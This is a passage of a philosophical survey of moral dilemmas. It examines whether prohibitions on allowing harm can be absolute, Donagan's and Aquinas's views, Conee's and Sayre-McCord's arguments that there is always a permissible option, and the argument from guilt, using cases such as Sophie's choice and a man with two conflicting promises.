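Even when the rules forbid only actions, though, an agent can't always comply by doing nothing. Rajczi mentions a murderer who has pushed a boulder down a hill towards three people and can stop it only by pushing somebody else in front of it. If he now does nothing, he completes three murders. It can also be unclear what counts as doing nothing. In Suikkanen's button case, letting go causes one harm and continuing to press causes a far worse one, and neither is obviously the inactive option.

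### Can allowing something be absolutely prohibited?

Rajczi concludes that people who believe in dilemmas need absolute prohibitions on allowing certain things to happen. Suppose, as in the sort of case Thomas Nagel discussed, that torturing a terrorist is the only way to stop a bomb from destroying a city. If torture is absolutely prohibited and allowing the deaths is not, one must not torture. If neither is absolutely prohibited, one must weigh the reasons. There is a dilemma only if both torturing and allowing the deaths are absolutely prohibited. Rajczi suspects that people's instincts about dilemmas come from their views on absolute prohibitions, not from agglomeration or the other principles that philosophers usually argue over.

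This argument assumes Brink's view that when two duties are equally strong, the only duty left is to satisfy one or the other. If both duties remain in force, as some believers in dilemmas hold, a dilemma does not require an absolute prohibition. Rajczi acknowledges that Sinnott-Armstrong allows for dilemmas in a different way, so Rajczi's conclusion holds for most believers at best.

Rajczi argues that allowing one's children to starve is not absolutely prohibited, though it may seem an obvious example of an allowing that is. He imagines a parent who can feed them only by murdering someone and taking his food. Murder still seems wrong, so he infers that the parent may let the children starve. That inference assumes that the parent has some permissible option, and a believer in dilemmas can reply that both choices are wrong. One could also narrow the rule so that it forbids letting one's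 children starve *when one could easily avoid it*. Rajczi thinks this evades the question, though he admits that it is hard to say how finely to divide actions into types.

Rajczi thinks that such prohibitions may well be possible. Everybody agrees that it is sometimes wrong to allow something to happen, so it isn't absurd to suppose that some kind of allowing is always wrong.

The main objection he considers is that an absolute prohibition cannot depend on how much is at stake, since otherwise one could commit a murder to prevent a larger number of murders. Yet Agamemnon is supposed to face a dilemma because sparing his daughter would bring harm to a great many of his troops. Allowing a million people to die is no different in nature from allowing nine hundred thousand to die, so there can't be an absolute prohibition that begins at a million. Such a rule would also imply a dilemma for someone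 who had to let either a million people or a million million die.

Rajczi grants that this defeats many of the standard examples. He replies that there could instead be an absolute prohibition on allowing *anyone* to die, which depends on the nature of the act and not on the number of deaths.

The reply avoids the inconsistency, but the new rule is very hard to believe. Under it, someone who can save only one of two drowning strangers would do wrong whichever she saved. Nearly everyone else would also do wrong nearly all the time, since there is almost always someone they could save but don't. A rule about one's own children is much more credible. It doesn't depend on numbers either, and it applies to Sophie, though not to Agamemnon's duty to his troops. Its supporters would have to accept that it makes the case of the starving children a dilemma.

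An opponent could also accept absolute prohibitions on both doing and allowing, and add a principle that ranks them when they conflict. The prohibitions might still count as absolute, because nobody may violate one merely to achieve an ordinary good, for example by killing a scapegoat to please a crowd. Rajczi expects believers in dilemmas to answer that prohibitions based on justice and prohibitions based on utility have no common ranking. They don't need that answer in Sophie's case, because the rule against allowing one's child to die conflicts with itself, so there are no separate prohibitions to rank.

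Finally, one could argue in reverse that because the familiar arguments from the logic of "ought" rule out dilemmas, they also rule out absolute prohibitions on allowing something. Rajczi answers that those arguments don't explain *why* allowing something could never be absolutely prohibited. Someone who has looked for an explanation and found none may reasonably distrust them. He thinks that if the other objections also fail, people ought to become agnostic about dilemmas. That seems fair, but he also calls the main arguments for dilemmas "quite weak", and having no good reason to exclude a prohibition isn't much of a reason to believe in it.

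### Promises and roles

Promises create duties that a person can violate by doing nothing. David breaks two promises by sitting still, so he can't escape that way, as the man hiding the fugitive does. An absolute rule against breaking promises, like the one in Vallentyne's club, therefore already prohibits certain omissions, and it involves no threshold of deaths. But it seems doubtful that promises are this strict, and hardly anyone thinks the promise to meet for lunch is.

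Roles create duties too. Lifeguards must rescue swimmers in situations where most other people need not, and lawyers must keep their clients' secrets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a client tells a defence lawyer where a dead body is, the lawyer may have a general obligation to tell the family and a professional obligation not to. It seems implausible that either kind of obligation always overrides the other. One person can also have several roles. In Margaret Edson's play *Wit*, Dr Kelekian is a patient's oncologist, a medical researcher and a teacher of junior doctors, and his treatment of the patient seems morally questionable partly because he is trying to fill all three roles.

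The best-known case is the politician with "dirty hands". Michael Walzer argued in 1973 that rulers ought to do what is best for the state and also ought to obey the moral rules that bind everyone. A candidate may have to make a deal with a dishonest ward boss to win an election and do good in office. A ruler may have to authorise torture to uncover a bomb plot. Walzer regards such situations as genuine dilemmas, but he thinks the politician should choose the good of the community.

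McConnell agrees that people who are friends, citizens, workers and spouses will face conflicts, but he denies that this establishes dilemmas, because one duty may still override the other. The number of roles a person has affects how often duties conflict, but not whether the overridden duty remains in force. To show that it does, someone who believes in dilemmas needs a further claim about the duties themselves.

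### Requirements that no benefit can offset

Lisa Tessman makes such a claim. In *Moral Failure* (2016), a reply to critics of her 2015 book of the same name, she distinguishes negotiable from non-negotiable moral requirements. A negotiable requirement concerns something one can replace or compensate for, and it lapses when a stronger requirement overrides it. The lunch date is presumably negotiable, since you can buy your friend lunch next week. A non-negotiable requirement still binds even when it has become impossible to fulfil.

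According to the review of *Moral Failure* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tessman considers a requirement non-negotiable if it protects a unique value with no substitute and if violating it imposes "a cost that no one should have to bear". She identifies such burdens using the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities central to human dignity. An act that pushes someone below an acceptable level of these capabilities is a serious wrong. The level applies to each person separately, so the objection about numbers doesn't affect it.

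All three of Sophie's options violate a non-negotiable requirement. Both options also do so in another of Tessman's cases, in which a parent must either smother a crying baby or let its cries lead killers to a group that includes the baby. A rule against killing would permit the parent to do nothing, while weighing the deaths would permit smothering the baby. Tessman can agree that one option is better when deciding what to do and still hold that the parent fails morally by taking it.

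She also gives up the principle that "ought" implies "can", so her view implies that some failures are unavoidable even when no requirements conflict. If somebody needs an irreparable harm to be repaired, a person can be required to repair it and will fall short whatever they do.

Tessman herself notices a difficulty. Suppose a government can't afford both basic health care for everyone and an expensive treatment that prolongs life. If both are non-negotiable requirements, it violates one whichever it funds. Yet once it has spent the money on basic care, people may become less inclined to think morality ever required the expensive treatment. The reviewer takes this as a sign that the principle that "ought" implies "can" is still appealing, and would prefer to keep "requirement" for demands that can guide action.

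No child should have to suffer what Sophie's child suffers, but this doesn't settle who wronged the child, and the obvious answer is the guard. Tessman says that Sophie fails too, but isn't to blame for it. In Sayre-McCord's stronger sense of "wrong", a failure without blame amounts to a genuine dilemma only if guilt is appropriate. Tessman's reasons for trusting the feeling of having failed come largely from the psychology of moral emotion.

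### Rules with built-in conditions

Absolute rules need not conflict if their content prevents it. Alan Donagan defended a morality of this kind in *The Theory of Morality* (1977). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that moral rules hold without exception, but each contains tacit conditions that account for the apparent exceptions. The rule about promises, for example, might really be "keep your promises unless someone urgently needs your help". Staying with the accident victim would then not break the rule, so no rule has to override another.

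Donagan pointed out that two absolute prohibitions, such as those on lying and killing, need never conflict, because a person can obey both by refraining. A rule that tells people to promote the well-being of others is more likely to create a conflict, since it requires them to act. Donagan limited this duty in two ways. It extends only to permissible means, because one may not do evil so that good may come of it, and it leaves people free to choose among many ways of helping. The duty to help therefore does not conflict with a prohibition, because it never requires helping by prohibited means.

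Aquinas handled a medieval case in a similar way. A priest at mass must drink the wine remaining in the chalice, but somebody has poisoned it. If he drinks it, he either kills himself or tempts God to save him by a miracle. According to Mann, Aquinas's answer implies that the rule as stated leaves out a relevant circumstance, and that a priest does nothing wrong by leaving poisoned wine undrunk. Mann thinks Jephthah's vow is a harder case. In the Bible, Jephthah vows that if God gives him victory, he will sacrifice the first creature he sees on returning home, which turns out to be his daughter. Aquinas implies in one article that Jephthah should not keep the vow and says in the next that every vow must be kept. One can read the two articles as either consistent or inconsistent.

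Adding a condition to a rule can always remove a conflict, but the condition needs some support apart from the conflict it removes. Donagan's limit on the duty to help has such support, because many people already believe that good ends don't justify evil means. But if naming a child for the guard is an evil means, Sophie has no duty to save either child in that way, and she must let both die. If it is not, she may name either. Either way, she has a permissible option, but Donagan's morality would still need a way to determine which description is right.

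Donagan wrote that the alleged examples of dilemmas "arose only in moral codes I considered barbarous or barbarously interpreted". A believer in dilemmas could reply that a code with enough conditions to avoid every conflict leaves out some of the claims that people have on one another.

### Dilemmas of one's own making

Donagan did accept one kind of dilemma. Someone who knowingly makes two conflicting promises will break one of them whatever happens, and Donagan thought that such a person has no permissible option. The distinction between these *self-imposed* dilemmas and those that the world imposes on a blameless person goes back to Aquinas. He called a person who will sin whatever he does "perplexed", either simply or only given some earlier fault. Mann thinks there is powerful evidence that Aquinas accepted only perplexity that results from a fault.

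Aquinas's own examples differ from the two promises. In *Whether wicked men sin in administering the sacraments*, he considers a priest in a state of mortal sin whose office obliges him to minister. The priest sins whether he ministers unworthily or neglects his office. But he can repent and then minister lawfully, so he lacks a permissible option only on the assumption that he wishes to remain in sin. *Summa Theologiae 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6* gives a similar account of a man who seeks empty glory. He sins whether he does his duty for glory or fails to do it, but he can abandon the bad intention.

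A mistaken conscience works in the same way. In *Question Seventeen* of his disputed questions on truth, Aquinas argues that a man who believes God commands him to fornicate sins if he refuses, because he is willing to disobey God, and also sins if he acts on the belief. He can escape by correcting the belief. Pruss (2020), in *Real dilemmas, alas*, derives a dilemma from a similar rule. If people are obliged to do whatever they believe to be obligatory, then someone who believes both that all killing is wrong and that one must kill in a just war is obliged to kill and obliged not to. This person can also escape, by giving up one of the beliefs, although perhaps not in time.

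If David had remembered at half past four, he could have asked his friend to release him from the promise, much as the priest can repent. By five it is too late for that, and no change in his beliefs or intentions will let him make both calls.

Philosophers who accept self-imposed dilemmas think these dilemmas do no damage to a moral theory, because a person who had obeyed all its rules would never face one. McConnell leaves open whether they occur, but reserves the term "genuine moral dilemma" for predicaments that arise through no fault of the person's own. If only self-imposed dilemmas were possible, he says, nobody would be tempted to call moral reasoning incoherent. Donagan could still advise a person who has promised too much, because he held that anyone who must choose between evils should choose the least.

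Thomas Hill and others reject even self-imposed dilemmas. People are often guilty of something, and Hill holds that morality still requires them "to decide conscientiously and to act rightly from that point on". A theory should therefore specify what a person ought to do now, however the situation arose. It would be of little practical use if it gave no guidance whenever someone had already done wrong.

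This is not quite enough to refute Donagan, because his theory does give advice, which is to choose the lesser evil. The two sides disagree about whether someone who follows that advice does wrong again. Hill's side can naturally say that the person did wrong by making the second promise, and can now act rightly by keeping whichever promise matters more. Saying that he also does wrong at five seems to blame him twice for the same fault. Donagan's side can answer that making a promise in bad faith and breaking it are two wrongs, and that the person left waiting for a call has a complaint about the broken promise.

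Unlike the person in Donagan's example, David didn't know that his promises conflicted. If he forgot through carelessness, one could call his predicament self-imposed. If he wasn't to blame for forgetting, Donagan must say that one of the promises contains some condition that releases him.

| View | David forgot through carelessness | David forgot blamelessly |
|---|---|---|
| The club's rule against breaking promises | Every option is wrong | Every option is wrong |
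| Self-imposed dilemmas only (Aquinas, Donagan) | Every option may be wrong | Some option is permissible |
| No dilemmas of either kind (Hill) | Some option is permissible | Some option is permissible |

Oddly, in the middle row, whether David may call his wife at five depends on how careful he was when he spoke to his friend, even though the two promises, the two people waiting and the three options are the same in both columns. Carelessness is a good reason to criticise him for making the second promise, but it is harder to see why it should make calling his wife wrong.

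## Whether morality guarantees a permissible option

If Hill is right that people can always act rightly from now on, morality never leaves anyone without a permissible option. Club rules don't guarantee this, so something particular to morality would have to explain the guarantee. Earl Conee tried to explain it in "Why Moral Dilemmas Are Impossible" (1989). He had already rejected dilemmas in 1982, when he called the idea of a conflict between two absolute obligations "absolutely, unconditionally, and not merely prima facie incredible" (quoted by Sayre-McCord).

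Conee argued in 1982 that a dilemma would make some obligatory action forbidden. Believers in dilemmas can answer this argument by rejecting deontic consistency. His 1989 argument starts instead from the idea that the moral status of an action depends partly on its alternatives.

### The best lives open to a person

Vallentyne sets out the later argument in three premises:

1. In an obligation dilemma, each of two incompatible actions is morally obligatory.
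2. If an action is morally obligatory, a person has to perform it to satisfy the dictates of morality.
3. If a person has to perform an action to satisfy the dictates of morality, the person performs it in all the morally best lives he or she can then lead.

Suppose David has an obligation to make each call. By the second and third premises, he calls his wife at five in all the best lives open to him, and he also calls his friend at five in all of them. But he can't make both calls in any life, and at least one life must be best, so he can't have both obligations. (The assumption that some life is best is safe if there are finitely many lives and a "best" life is one that no other life beats, as under the lenient rule for incomparable options.)

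Vallentyne accepts the first two premises and finds two problems with the third. The smaller problem is that the third premise makes the status of an action depend on the rest of a person's life. Someone might lead a more honest life overall by telling one lie today. If the best life contains the lie, the premise implies no obligation to refrain from it, though many people think lying is wrong whatever comes later.

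One can avoid this by ranking lives according to the actions in them. Vallentyne suggests, roughly, that one life is better than another if, by some moment, the second contains a violation of a moral constraint and the first does not. Any life with today's lie in it then ranks below every life that is still free of violations tonight. This doesn't yet work for David's case, because David breaks a promise at five in every life open to him. None of those lives ranks above another, so calling nobody comes out as good as calling his wife. A better version would also count the violations.

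Vallentyne's main objection is that the third premise makes morality too demanding. The best lives open to you may all involve giving away much of your income, while a life in which you give less may still be acceptable.

This objection applies to Conee's own wording, which equates a person's obligations with what the person does in the most nearly ideal life. It applies less clearly to the premise, which implies that every obligatory action occurs in the best lives but allows those lives to include actions that aren't obligatory. Someone with a less demanding view of morality can therefore accept the premise, provided that the best lives are morally acceptable. Believers in dilemmas deny that they always are. They think even the best life David can still lead involves wronging somebody.

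### When the best is not good enough

Conee foresaw the complaint about demandingness and noted that he could weaken the third premise. In the weaker version, whatever morality requires a person to do occurs in every available life that is *good enough*.

Vallentyne replies that "good enough" has two readings. On the *comparative* reading, at least one option is guaranteed to be good enough. For example, the standard might require an option to be at least as good as half or more of its alternatives. On the *general* reading, there is no such guarantee. His example is a standard that rules out every breach of a moral constraint.

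The table shows how these two standards and an intermediate one apply to David if we judge his possible lives only by how many promises he breaks at five. In the last column, he has also promised to call his brother.

| What makes a life good enough | Two promised calls | Three promised calls |
|---|---|---|
| It equals or beats half or more of its alternatives | Any life in which he makes a call | Any life in which he makes a call |
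| He breaks at most one promise | Any life in which he makes a call | None |
| He breaks no promise | None | None |

On the comparative reading, Conee's argument succeeds if the premise is true, because two incompatible actions can't both occur in every life in a set that has at least one member. But believers in dilemmas will reject the premise, since they think that sometimes nothing a person can do is good enough.

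On the general reading, they can accept the premise, but then the argument fails. If no life is good enough, it is trivially true both that David calls his wife in all the good-enough lives and that he calls his friend in all of them.

The word "comparative" is a little misleading here, because a rule can compare options and still reject all of them. A rule that permits an option only if it is 15 per cent better than every other can do this. Opponents of dilemmas need a guarantee that at least one option is permissible. A race has a winner as long as anybody finishes, but every candidate can fail an examination with a fixed pass mark. A person can think that morality is more like the examination without misunderstanding what a standard is.

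Conee suggested that people believe in dilemmas because they confuse what is obligatory with what is ideal. An ideal life contains no broken promises, but it doesn't follow that one always has an obligation not to break a promise. Vallentyne answers that believers in dilemmas need not be confused in this way. They can agree that an ideal life would include giving a good deal to the poor while denying that anyone has an obligation to give that much. They think only that whether an action is good enough sometimes doesn't depend on the alternatives.

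This reply seems right, though it does not show that Conee's conception of morality is false, and Vallentyne doesn't claim that it does.

A parallel argument against prohibition dilemmas has the same weakness:

1. In a moral prohibition dilemma, no feasible action is permissible.
2. If no feasible action is permissible, no feasible action is sufficient to satisfy the dictates of morality.
3. If no feasible action is sufficient for that, the person can't lead any life that is morally good enough.

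Vallentyne finds all three premises plausible, but they entail only that someone in a prohibition dilemma has no good-enough life available. To show that such dilemmas are impossible, an opponent has to add that everyone always has a good-enough life available. A person who believes in prohibition dilemmas will deny this, so the opponent needs an independent reason for it.

### Ties and disjunctive obligations

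One possible reason lies in how duties are weighed against each other. If "ought" expresses the result of comparing the alternatives, as Ohlsson (1990) explains, two incompatible actions can't both be what one ought to do, because each would have to be better than the other, all things considered. Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that this is impossible, so he asks only that neither requirement *override* the other. A requirement can remain in force without overriding its rival, as long as its rival doesn't override it.

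According to Ohlsson, Conee objected in 1989 that when two options are equally good, the two requirements are also both non-overridden. Such ties are common, and most don't trouble anyone.

Brink and Zimmerman hold that a tie leaves only a disjunctive obligation, to do one thing or the other. Brink argues that this analysis is morally acceptable and rests on an independently attractive account of the two kinds of obligation.

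The case of the two drowning strangers supports this approach better than the donor's choice between charities does, because each stranger, if alone in the water, would have been owed a rescue. When these two obligations are equally strong and can't both be met, there seems to be only a single duty to save one person. A believer in dilemmas might answer that the duty to strangers was only ever a duty to save as many as one can, in which case there was never a conflict.

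That answer doesn't apply to David, who promised to call his wife, not to keep as many promises as he could. On the disjunctive account, he ought to call either his wife or his friend. Oddly, if he calls nobody, neither of them can truly say "You ought to have called me". Each can say only "You ought to have called one of us", although he has broken a separate promise to each. An opponent of dilemmas can make this less odd by adding a conditional duty to call his wife if he isn't going to call his friend, and vice versa. Each then has their own complaint if he calls nobody. If he calls one, the other may be owed an apology, but not because he acted wrongly in making that call.

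Opponents of dilemmas give the same answer about Sophie as about the drowning strangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that saving one child is the best she can do. Believers in dilemmas will reply that rescuing one child does nothing to meet the other child's claim. Opponents can agree, since rescuing one stranger does nothing for the other either. The two sides disagree over whether a child's claim on a parent, unlike a stranger's claim on a rescuer, still binds when it conflicts with an equal claim. The disjunctive account gives no reason to think the two kinds of claim are alike in this respect, and Sophie's case is where people are least willing to accept the answer given for strangers.

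### Why the reply suits duties better than bans

Some philosophers find the disjunctive reply less plausible for prohibition dilemmas, and the logic of the reply supports them. If we start from David's two duties to act, the disjunctive duty to call his wife or his friend rules out calling nobody. If we start instead from prohibitions on each of his three options, the corresponding disjunctive duty is to refrain from at least one of them. Because he can take only one option, he fulfills that duty whatever he does, even if he calls nobody.

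The same thing happens if we start from weak obligations. When no option is permissible, calling nobody is weakly obligatory too, so a duty to do one of the weakly obligatory things rules out none of David's options. The reply therefore works only for the duties that David would list, not for verdicts about his options.

In Sophie's case, if all three options are prohibited, a duty to obey one prohibition or another would allow her to refuse to choose, in which case both children would die. To rule that out, an opponent has to say that refusing is worse than choosing and that the best available option is never really wrong. That may well be true, but it is the comparative standard Conee needed, so it can't independently support that standard.

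### A fairer counterpart for every theory

Sayre-McCord offers a moral reason to think that there is always a permissible option. He starts from a gut reaction to Sophie's case, that saying she does wrong whatever she does treats a victim as a wrongdoer by holding her to standards she cannot meet. He compares this to a God who arranges things so that people can't keep all his commandments and then condemns them for failing, and to a legal system under which a person breaks the law, and becomes liable to punishment, whatever he or she does. People would have a legitimate complaint against either.

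He uses "unfair" to mean only that demanding the impossible is morally objectionable in some way. The complaint is stronger when the sanction is heavier. If people merely noted violations and forgot them, nobody would have much to complain about, so the argument applies only to "wrong" in the sense that involves blame or guilt.

The strategy resembles a dominance argument in decision theory, which shows that one option is better than the others however things turn out. But Sayre-McCord claims that each plausible theory that allows dilemmas has its own better version, which he calls its *fairer counterpart*. He does not claim that any single theory is better than all the theories that allow dilemmas.

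We construct the counterpart by adding an exception clause to the original theory. Where the original implies that a person ought to do A and ought to do B, and the person cannot do both, the counterpart instead implies that the person ought to do A or B. In symbols, O(A or B) replaces O(A) and O(B). If the original contains many basic principles and incommensurable values, so does the counterpart. Other duties still apply, so some ways of doing A or B may be impermissible.

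The argument then has seven steps:

1. Every moral theory that yields dilemmas demands the impossible.
2. Every such theory has a fairer counterpart, which yields no dilemmas but otherwise reaches the same conclusions on the same grounds.
3. Other things equal, a theory with dilemmas is worse than one without, at least because its demands are unfair.
4. In a choice between the two counterparts, no opposing reason favours the one with dilemmas.
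5. So for any theory with dilemmas there is a better theory without them.
6. Any plausible theory recognises that demanding the impossible is unfair.
7. So any plausible theory with dilemmas is worse, by its own standards, than its fairer counterpart.

To conclude that there are no dilemmas, Sayre-McCord also assumes that we should believe in them only if we have reason to think the best moral theory allows them.

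The sixth step requires only that a plausible theory count the unfairness as a drawback, even if other considerations outweigh it. Most believers in dilemmas, whom Sayre-McCord imagines saying "Life is unfair", accept this, since they regard Sophie's situation as tragic partly because she can't meet the demands on her.

Williams's followers might object to the first step, because if we reject agglomeration, morality never makes a single demand that David can't meet. But this hardly removes the complaint. If a citizen faced punishment because nobody could obey all the laws together, it would not comfort him to hear that he could obey each one separately.

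The second step is harder to defend for prohibition dilemmas. As David's three options showed, turning a set of prohibitions into a disjunction may leave a person free to do anything. If a theory absolutely forbids handing over a child, adding a duty to save one child or the other does not lift that prohibition. The exception clause would have to suspend some of the prohibitions, and choosing which ones would require a ranking of the options. The clause is easy enough to write for a rule against breaking promises, since it can require people in a conflict to break as few promises as possible.

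### A better morality or a better theory of morality

In Sayre-McCord's favourite objection, the critic grants nearly all of this. The critic says that the counterpart may describe a better morality, but it doesn't follow that it is a better theory of the morality we have.

He illustrates the difference with the law. Suppose some people spend the day working out what their country's laws are, then discuss over a beer what the laws ought to be. By the end of the evening they may have designed a much fairer system. That gives them a reason to work for new laws, but no reason to revise what they concluded during the day. Likewise, the unfairness of dilemmas may be a reason to wish there were none, but it is no reason to conclude that there are none.

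He replies that moral theories differ from theories of law in this respect. If the same people spent the day working out the principles of morality and found in the evening that other principles would be morally better, they would have reason to doubt the day's results. Working out the principles of morality includes working out which principles have a legitimate claim on our allegiance.

Enoch (2009) discusses this form of inference in general terms in *Wouldn't It Be Nice If p, Therefore, p (for a moral p)*. He accepts that such arguments are usually fallacious, but argues that they are valid for some moral claims, if the moral operator has a certain logical property. His notes give the pattern GGp → Gp, where G is an operator such as "it is good that". If it would be good for something to be good, then it is good. Sayre-McCord would need a mixed version, from "it would be fairer if saving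 one child were permissible" to "saving one child is permissible". Enoch raises only the possibility that a whole family of moral operators behaves like this.

A reply, *Wishful Thinking in Moral Theorizing* (2011), argues that his proposal would also let us infer that ours is the best of all possible worlds. If so, this pattern of inference can't be valid for every kind of moral evaluation.

In *A Better World*, Preston-Roedder (2014) defends a related argument that we have reason to believe a moral theory if it would be better if the theory were true. The improvement has to come from the theory's being true, not from people believing it or acting on it. According to the abstract, the defence rests on the view that a correct moral theory can't defeat itself in a certain way, and one of its two promising applications is an argument against the possibility of moral dilemmas.

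These arguments have some force. People who gave up the idea that children share their parents' guilt presumably did so because it is unfair to the children, and it would be strange to tell them that they had only found a reason to wish morality were different. But unfairness doesn't always count so heavily. An only child may have to do far more for a sick parent than someone with four siblings, which seems unfair, yet few would conclude that the only child owes no more. Removing the extra duty would leave the parent without care. Whether the inference from unfairness works seems to depend on what we would give up by making morality fairer, which the fourth step addresses.

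### What the exception clause might cost

Besides guilt, Sayre-McCord considers several drawbacks to removing dilemmas from a moral theory. He distinguishes a theory's principles from the evidence for them and from their conclusions about particular actions. If the evidence entailed the principles and the principles entailed the conclusions, nobody could remove a dilemma without rejecting the principles and some of the evidence. He thinks these connections are looser in real moral theories. Cases may support, without proving, the principle that we should never treat others as mere means, and a duty to respect others may support a conclusion about euthanasia without entailing it. Changing the conclusion about Sophie therefore needn't require many other changes to the theory.

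He concedes that the argument fails against a theory whose basic principles do entail incompatible obligations, adding, "Perhaps there are more such theories than I think." The rule of Vallentyne's club is an obvious example if one takes it as a moral principle. Given the facts about David, the rule entails that he does wrong whatever he does, so adding an exception changes the rule. A theory with only that rule would escape the argument anyway, because it has no standard of fairness. But a theory could combine strict promises with a concern for fairness, and its supporters could say that the exception destroys what they valued in the theory.

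The person whose claim goes unmet may lose something too. Under the original theory, David's friend can say that David wronged him by calling his wife. Under its counterpart, he can't, though David's promise still matters and may call for an apology. Whether this loss outweighs the gain in fairness to David is a moral question, and the fourth step assumes an answer. The trade looks better in Sophie's case, because the guard is still responsible for what happened to the child even if she did no wrong.

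Another worry is that if Sophie only has to save one child or the other, she might as well toss a coin, which seems repugnant. Sayre-McCord replies that being permitted to take either option doesn't mean she may choose between them in any way she likes. Tossing a coin might show too little appreciation of what is at stake, or be a way to avoid checking that both options are permissible. She might also have a separate duty to face such choices in a certain way. Tossing a coin could still be exactly right for other choices.

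Sartre's student may have a further reason not to decide by coin toss. Sinnott-Armstrong holds, in Philosophy Talk's *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Ambiguity*, that non-symmetrical dilemmas force people to choose what kind of person to be. The student can't make that choice by tossing a coin. But someone who denies that moral dilemmas exist can agree, because both options could be permissible even if the student has to choose what kind of person to be.

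Sayre-McCord is torn over whether morality can be fair or unfair. People do call constitutions and systems of rules unfair even when nobody enforces them, but they seem to be imagining what would happen if someone did. Perhaps only people and institutions can be unfair, in which case he thinks he could restate the argument in terms of how we would treat one another under different principles. If we accepted principles that allow dilemmas, we would unfairly blame people like Sophie, so we have less reason to accept those principles.

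The restated version doesn't treat morality as a lawmaker, and it makes the role of blame clearer. Tessman holds that Sophie fails but isn't to blame, so accepting this view wouldn't lead anyone to blame Sophie. The argument has little force against it unless Sophie's own guilt is also an unfair burden.

### What someone in a dilemma should do

Opponents also appeal to the practical purpose of morality. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, a theory guides action appropriately if it classifies each option as forbidden, merely permissible or obligatory. On a literal reading, a theory that forbids all three of David's options meets this definition, but it doesn't help him decide. That looks like a defect, since helping people decide is one of the main purposes of a moral theory.

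According to Sayre-McCord, John Rawls seems to have proposed a "lexical ordering" of principles, in which a later principle counts only once a person has satisfied the earlier ones, to avoid conflicting conclusions. This ordering would settle conflicts between different principles, but not Sophie's conflict, which comes from a single principle.

Believers in moral dilemmas usually rank the wrongs, as Walzer does when he tells the politician to put the community first. A person who accepts such a ranking can't conclude that her choice doesn't matter just because every option is wrong.

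Opponents will say that this concedes their point. If Sophie asks what she ought to do, all things considered, and the answer is "save one of them", then that is what she ought to do, and she can't do wrong by doing it. This follows on a comparative standard, but on the other kind of standard the least bad option may not be permissible, so one can recommend it as the least bad without implying that it is permissible. The demand for guidance therefore shows that a theory needs to rank options, but not that the top-ranked option is always permissible.

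Denying dilemmas doesn't always yield more guidance, either. A duty to save one child or the other doesn't settle which one Sophie should save. If the values at stake for Sartre's student are incomparable, the lenient rule permits him to go or to stay but gives him no way to choose.

Moral guidance also has limits when different people's obligations conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory can give each person a single clear instruction even when they can't all succeed. Erin Taylor argued in 2011 that the principle that "ought" implies "can" does not rule out such conflicts, though moral theories should minimise them. In 2022, Alexander Dietz described a more unusual conflict, between a small group that can itself make choices and one of its members. The group has an obligation to save two strangers, which it can do only if every member helps, but one member has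 an obligation to save her own child instead. Even if the theory clearly requires the mother to save her child, either she or the group will fail to meet an obligation.

A theory that ranks Sophie's wrongs and a theory that gives her a disjunctive duty, then, both lead to the advice to save one child. They differ over whether she does wrong by following it.

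## The argument from guilt

A believer in dilemmas who thinks Sophie does wrong even by saving a child can point to how she would feel afterwards. Bernard Williams (1965) and Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980) based the best-known argument for dilemmas on such feelings. Philosophers use the term *moral residue* for the guilt or regret that remains after someone acts in a moral conflict, and for any apology or compensation the person still owes.

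Williams compared conflicts of belief with conflicts of desire. If two of your beliefs conflict and you decide that one is false, you no longer believe it. But if you can satisfy only one of two desires, you may go on wanting what you gave up. Williams thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire, because an obligation you don't act on can survive as what he called a "remainder".

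The argument from guilt has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whichever option the person takes, guilt about it is appropriate afterwards.
2. Guilt is appropriate only if the person has done something wrong.
3. So whichever option the person takes, he or she does something wrong.

Sartre's student will probably feel guilty whether he abandons his mother to join the Free French or stays with her and keeps out of the fight. If guilt would be appropriate in both cases, and guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, then he does wrong whichever he chooses.

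According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McConnell (1996) divided what the argument must establish about guilt into four claims:

- The person feels remorse or guilt after acting.
- This feeling is appropriate.
- The person would also have felt remorse or guilt after meeting the other requirement instead.
- That feeling would have been equally appropriate.

What people feel, or would have felt, is a question for psychology. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether the feelings are appropriate.

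### Guilt, remorse and regret

According to the encyclopedia, guilt and remorse each combine a painful feeling with a belief that one has done wrong and is responsible for it. Regret can be just as painful, but it doesn't include that belief. Williams later described the thought in regret as something like "how much better if it had been otherwise". People can think this even about events they had no part in, such as a fire at a neighbour's house.

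Edmund Santurri gives the example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic on the battlefield to save his life. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she has done wrong.

Philosophers who reject moral dilemmas can therefore agree that Sophie ought to feel terrible but deny that she ought to feel guilty. The strength of her feeling doesn't settle whether guilt is appropriate, since regret can be as strong as remorse. Saying that guilt is appropriate means saying that she would be right to believe she did wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. McConnell and Conee both made this objection.

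Believers in dilemmas can answer that we judge the feeling before we judge the act. If Sophie felt no guilt, many people would think something was morally wrong with her. Sayre-McCord, who opposes dilemmas, similarly observes that the more easily Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter, the more vicious he seems. Perhaps, then, we can tell that guilt is appropriate without first deciding whether the act was wrong.

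The trouble with this answer is that "appropriate" has two meanings. A feeling can be appropriate because the belief it contains is true, or because a good person would have it. A good parent may worry about a child who is late home but safe. Similarly, a good mother might feel guilty in Sophie's position even if she had done nothing wrong. If Sophie felt no guilt, we would criticise her character, but we would learn little from that about whether her choice was wrong.

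*How Should One Feel?* (2002), a dissertation on the emotions that follow dilemmas, challenges the usual reasons for thinking guilt, remorse and regret appropriate. One reason is that these emotions show other people that we care about the moral end we didn't serve. Another is that they are an understandable by-product of a good moral education. Both could be true of someone who acted rightly. A third is that the emotions connect us with the wrongness of what we did, but this assumes that we did wrong. The dissertation concludes that a truly admirable person would not have these feelings. This is hard to believe of Sophie, but even someone who rejects that conclusion can accept that none of the three reasons shows that she did wrong.

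### Guilt and amends without wrongdoing

McConnell also uses an example to challenge the premise that guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing. A seven-year-old boy sledding carelessly down a side street skids under a car and dies. Bill, the driver, had the right of way, was keeping to the speed limit and could not have seen the boy coming. He did nothing wrong, but what he feels afterwards is best described as remorse or guilt.

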